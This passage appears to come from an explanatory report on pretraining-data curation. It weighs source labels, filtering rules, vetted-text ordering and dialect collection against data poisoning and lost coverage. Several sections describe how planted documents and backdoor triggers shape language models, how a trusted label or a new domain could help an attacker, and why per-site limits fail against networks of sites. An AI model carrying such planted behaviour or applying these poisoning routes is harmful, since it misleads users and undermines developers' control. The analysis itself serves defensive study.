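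Two further results suggest that labels could also help an attacker. When statements with the reliable tag were nearly always true, the model absorbed the occasional false ones more than it absorbed true statements from the unreliable source. So labels could make a falsehood planted in a trusted source more harmful than it would be without labels. In one test, the model also learned more from statements with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag. The team couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages. If the effect occurs in pretraining too, an attacker could benefit from registering a new domain.

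Tests of finished models show that most have learned little about source reliability from ordinary training. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a named news outlet had given another figure and asked again. The models were barely more likely to change their answers further for the more reliable outlet than for the less reliable one. An outlet's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small.

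Newer and larger models were better at rejecting claims that would have taken them further from the truth, but no better at telling good outlets from bad ones. The newest model in the test was GPT-5, so later models may do better. Some simple instructions helped, including asking a model to rate the source first.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts from invented sources, and 11 of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This seems at first to contradict Ashkinaze and colleagues, whose sources were all news outlets. The two results are compatible if models respond to the kind of source but have learned little about the record of a particular one, or give it little weight.

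A general preference for official sources is a poor guide to truth in a country whose government dictates the news. The preference is also fragile. Schuster and colleagues could reverse it by repeating the less credible source's claim, though a special round of fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

The two studies show that developers can't assume a model will give its sources appropriate weight unless it is trained to. But both put the source in the prompt, so neither shows what a model would do after pretraining on labelled text.

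### What labels can and can't do

Developers can also use labels to counter narrowing. A model trained on text from many countries tends to give one dominant answer, for example that the school year starts in September, which is wrong in Australia. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on English-language news, putting each article's web address, country and continent before its text. They then asked the same question about two countries with different answers and counted how often the model shifted towards the right answer for both.

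| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Both groups of models received the country in the prompt, so the difference comes from training. The difference is modest, and the larger model did much better either way. But labels seem to help a single model keep apart local facts that it would otherwise blend, so including sources that disagree does less harm.

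Labels could also help after something has gone wrong. *DebugLM* (2026) describes training a model to predict which dataset a response came from, so that developers can trace a bad behaviour to its origin. Each label covers a whole dataset, so a label for the scientific papers would narrow the search considerably, while one for Common Crawl would leave billions of pages to check.

Labels have three weaknesses as a defence against planted text. An attacker who edits a trusted encyclopedia gets the encyclopedia's label. Labels also protect ordinary users only if the developer adds a trusted one to each request, because a model without a label goes back to blending its sources. And a backdoor's trigger may never have appeared under a trusted label, so the training data doesn't determine whether the model will ignore the trigger or produce the planted behaviour when it sees the two together.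 Gao and colleagues measured abilities and toxic language, so their results don't answer that question.

### Vetted text last, and limits on each source

Many developers already train on the broad web first and on better text at the end. Later text tends to influence the model more, so putting vetted sources last might let a developer give them more weight while keeping the breadth of the web.

Late clean training has removed some planted behaviour, but not reliably. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor faded slowly under ordinary clean text and almost vanished when they trained against it directly. In Hu and colleagues' agents, the first stage of clean training made the problem worse. The backdoor was hard to detect straight after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, and the malicious commands appeared once the first stage taught it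 to them. Two more clean stages barely reduced these commands in the most successful attack.

Those stages consisted of conversations and command-line tasks, while a final phase of pretraining might contain trillions of tokens of journals and books. Hu and colleagues say the effect of such a phase on poison is unknown. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to planted gibberish, and to a planted switch into French, changes during training. A result from one point in training may therefore not hold at another.

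The order of the training data can also help an attacker who gets text into a vetted source. Developers often put Wikipedia in the final phase, where less text would follow a false sentence and weaken its effect. They should probably reserve that phase for fixed copies of sources that strangers can't edit.

Limiting repetition is simpler. In the exposure model, reducing the passes through an encyclopedia from four to two would cut exposures to planted edits from 240 to 120. Reflection's engineers based their limit on repeats on each page's quality grade, not on who published it.

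A limit on each site's share of the corpus would stop one enormous site from dominating a subject, but it would do little against an attacker with many sites. The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in a year across some 190 websites, or about 19,000 per site. At 500 tokens per article, that is 9.5 million tokens per site. If a developer limited every site to 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, each could contribute a billion tokens, so every site in the network would fall well under the limit. The limit would have to apply to owners instead, which would require finding out who owns each site. Even then, it would not stop a backdoor that needs only 420,000 tokens.

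### Separate rules for separate kinds of text

Part of the narrowing comes from filtering rules that work well only for some kinds of page. Many filters drop pages with too few letters or too many symbols, which removes mathematics along with garbled text.

Reflection's engineers avoided this by sorting pages before filtering them. Classifiers picked out mathematics, program code and science, and each group got its own filtering rules. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the standard rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of these groups. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the distinct text in the corpus. The engineers had approved this text by their own standards, so the figure measures how much the two sets of rules differ, not how much ability the model would have lost.

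Their way of finding rules would work for other kinds of text too. A language model graded a sample of each group from 0 to 4, and the engineers scored each possible rule by:

efficiency = (average grade of what remains − average grade before) ÷ share of text removed

A rule that raises the average from 1.5 to 1.8 by removing 30% of the text scores 1. A rule that raises it to 1.7 by removing 10% scores 2, because it gives more improvement per page removed. Random removal scores 0. The engineers also read samples of what the leading rules would discard. The rules they chose removed 68% of the remaining general English text but only 15% of the science.

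*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, using a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan. The team dropped five common filtering rules, relaxed three others, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules altogether. They kept 87.3% of the pages, compared with 32.6% under the usual rules, and then used a model to remove badly written ones. Models with 3 billion parameters performed 1.8% better on average when trained on this corpus than on strong rival corpora. The team also changed how it removed duplicates and chose pages, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new rules alone.

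Gentler rules also let in more planted text. If planted pages passed at the same rate as other pages, 2.7 times as many would get through CuraWeb's first stage. Technical text deserves particular care because Hu and colleagues' most effective planted documents read like ordinary notes about software, and a page like that could skip the first stage.

Other researchers have gone back to pages that a quality score ranked too low. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) started from an Amazon corpus sorted into 200 quality grades. Amazon mainly uses the top grade. They labelled pages by several properties, including how much reasoning a page contained and how long its information would stay useful, and searched for the best combinations. Their best filter selected text from the nine grades just below the top. This text improved results over those grades unfiltered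 by 12.1% in reasoning, 9.5% in coding and 2.0% in general knowledge. It also beat the unfiltered top grade by 6.7% in reasoning and 13.7% in coding.

So a single quality score throws away useful text. But the method does more to restore a model's skills than to restore the range of people represented in its training text. The strongest single property was lasting usefulness, and 88.9% of the most time-sensitive pages were news or opinion. Another filter kept only "completely universal" text, which improved reasoning and coding but slightly hurt general knowledge, because it removed material on local law, customs and history. A developer who used both filters would get a model that was better at coding but worse on questions about particular places.

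A developer could use the same approach for the opposite purpose, by putting dialect pages or school newspapers in a group of their own and comparing each page only with others in the group. The pages would be hard to find, because software labels dialect so unreliably that the developer would need readers who know it.

### Collecting what is missing

No filter can recover writing that never reached the web. The ROOTS corpus, which the BigScience workshop completed in 2022, is the best-known early large-scale attempt to fill such gaps. Participants chose and documented the sources for about 62% of the text, and the rest came from a web crawl.

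Stricter terms can limit what a project collects. The Dutch GPT-NL team insisted on permission and ended up with many council documents, but lacked a well-known collection of spoken Dutch.

Speech is the obvious way to reach people who seldom write online. As a rough estimate, assume that an hour of conversation costs $100 to record and transcribe, including a payment to the speakers. At about 150 words a minute, that hour gives 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens.

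| Goal | Hours of speech | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | about 8,300 | about $830,000 |
| 10 billion tokens (0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus) | about 830,000 | about $83 million |

The price is invented, but at roughly that scale, a large developer could easily afford the first goal for several dialects. The second would be a major project, and a small developer could afford neither.

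The smaller amount might be enough. If 420,000 planted tokens can teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, 100 million tokens of a dialect should have some effect on it. But understanding a dialect is much harder than producing gibberish, so a developer would have to test the model on questions from the dialect's speakers and collect more text if it failed.

Speakers may also want payment, limits on how developers use their words, or the right to withdraw them. Source labels would make these terms easier to keep, because the developer could find everything a group had contributed. The labels would also help with security if someone knows the contributors.

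### Four policies compared

A developer can combine these methods. The last policy in the table below is a filtered crawl with source labels, rules suited to each kind of text, limits on repetition, vetted text at the end of training, and collected material to fill the gaps. Cells marked M rest mainly on measurement, and cells marked R rest mainly on reasoning.

| Policy | Poison exposure | Ability | Coverage | Who can object |
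|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open crawl | About 1 attempted comment in 41 gets in (M) | Wastes computing power on poor text at today's budgets (M) | Widest range of web writing, but little from people who are rarely online (R) | Site owners, by blocking crawlers (M) |
| Filtered crawl | About 1 in 770 (M) | Strong on both academic and everyday tests (M) | Loses much dialect and personal writing (M) | Site owners, though writers rarely learn that a filter rejected them (R) |
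| Closed list | Probably the lowest, if strangers can't edit the listed sources (R) | Close to web text on science, behind it on everyday tests (M) | Few blogs, hobby pages or news (M) | Anyone who can read the list, if the developer publishes it (R) |
| Labelled mix with targeted collection | Similar to the filtered crawl (R) | Labels save a third or more of the training text in small models (M) | Could be the widest, if the developer pays for collection (R) | Site owners, and contributors under agreed terms (R) |

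The first two exposure figures come from Graf and colleagues' simulation of planted comments, with and without the quality filters. The filters made an attacker's job about 18 times harder, mainly by shrinking the corpus. The closed list's ability and coverage are based on the Common Pile, which includes public forums. A list without those forums would be safer and probably narrower.

The most important gap in the evidence is how exposed the labelled mix is to planted documents. To test this directly, researchers could train the same model under each policy, starting from the same crawl with the same planted documents, some on unknown sites and some on trusted ones. They could then try the trigger with a trusted label, with an unknown label and with no label.

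Until someone runs such a test, labels are an easy addition to other defences. Most crawls already record the web address of every page, and Gao and colleagues found that using it added almost no computation to training. It would be a mistake, though, to let in more doubtful text because it carries a label. A developer of a coding agent, where one planted command could do serious damage, has good reason to keep a closed list of sources for technical notes while still taking recipes, local news and hobby pages from the wider web.
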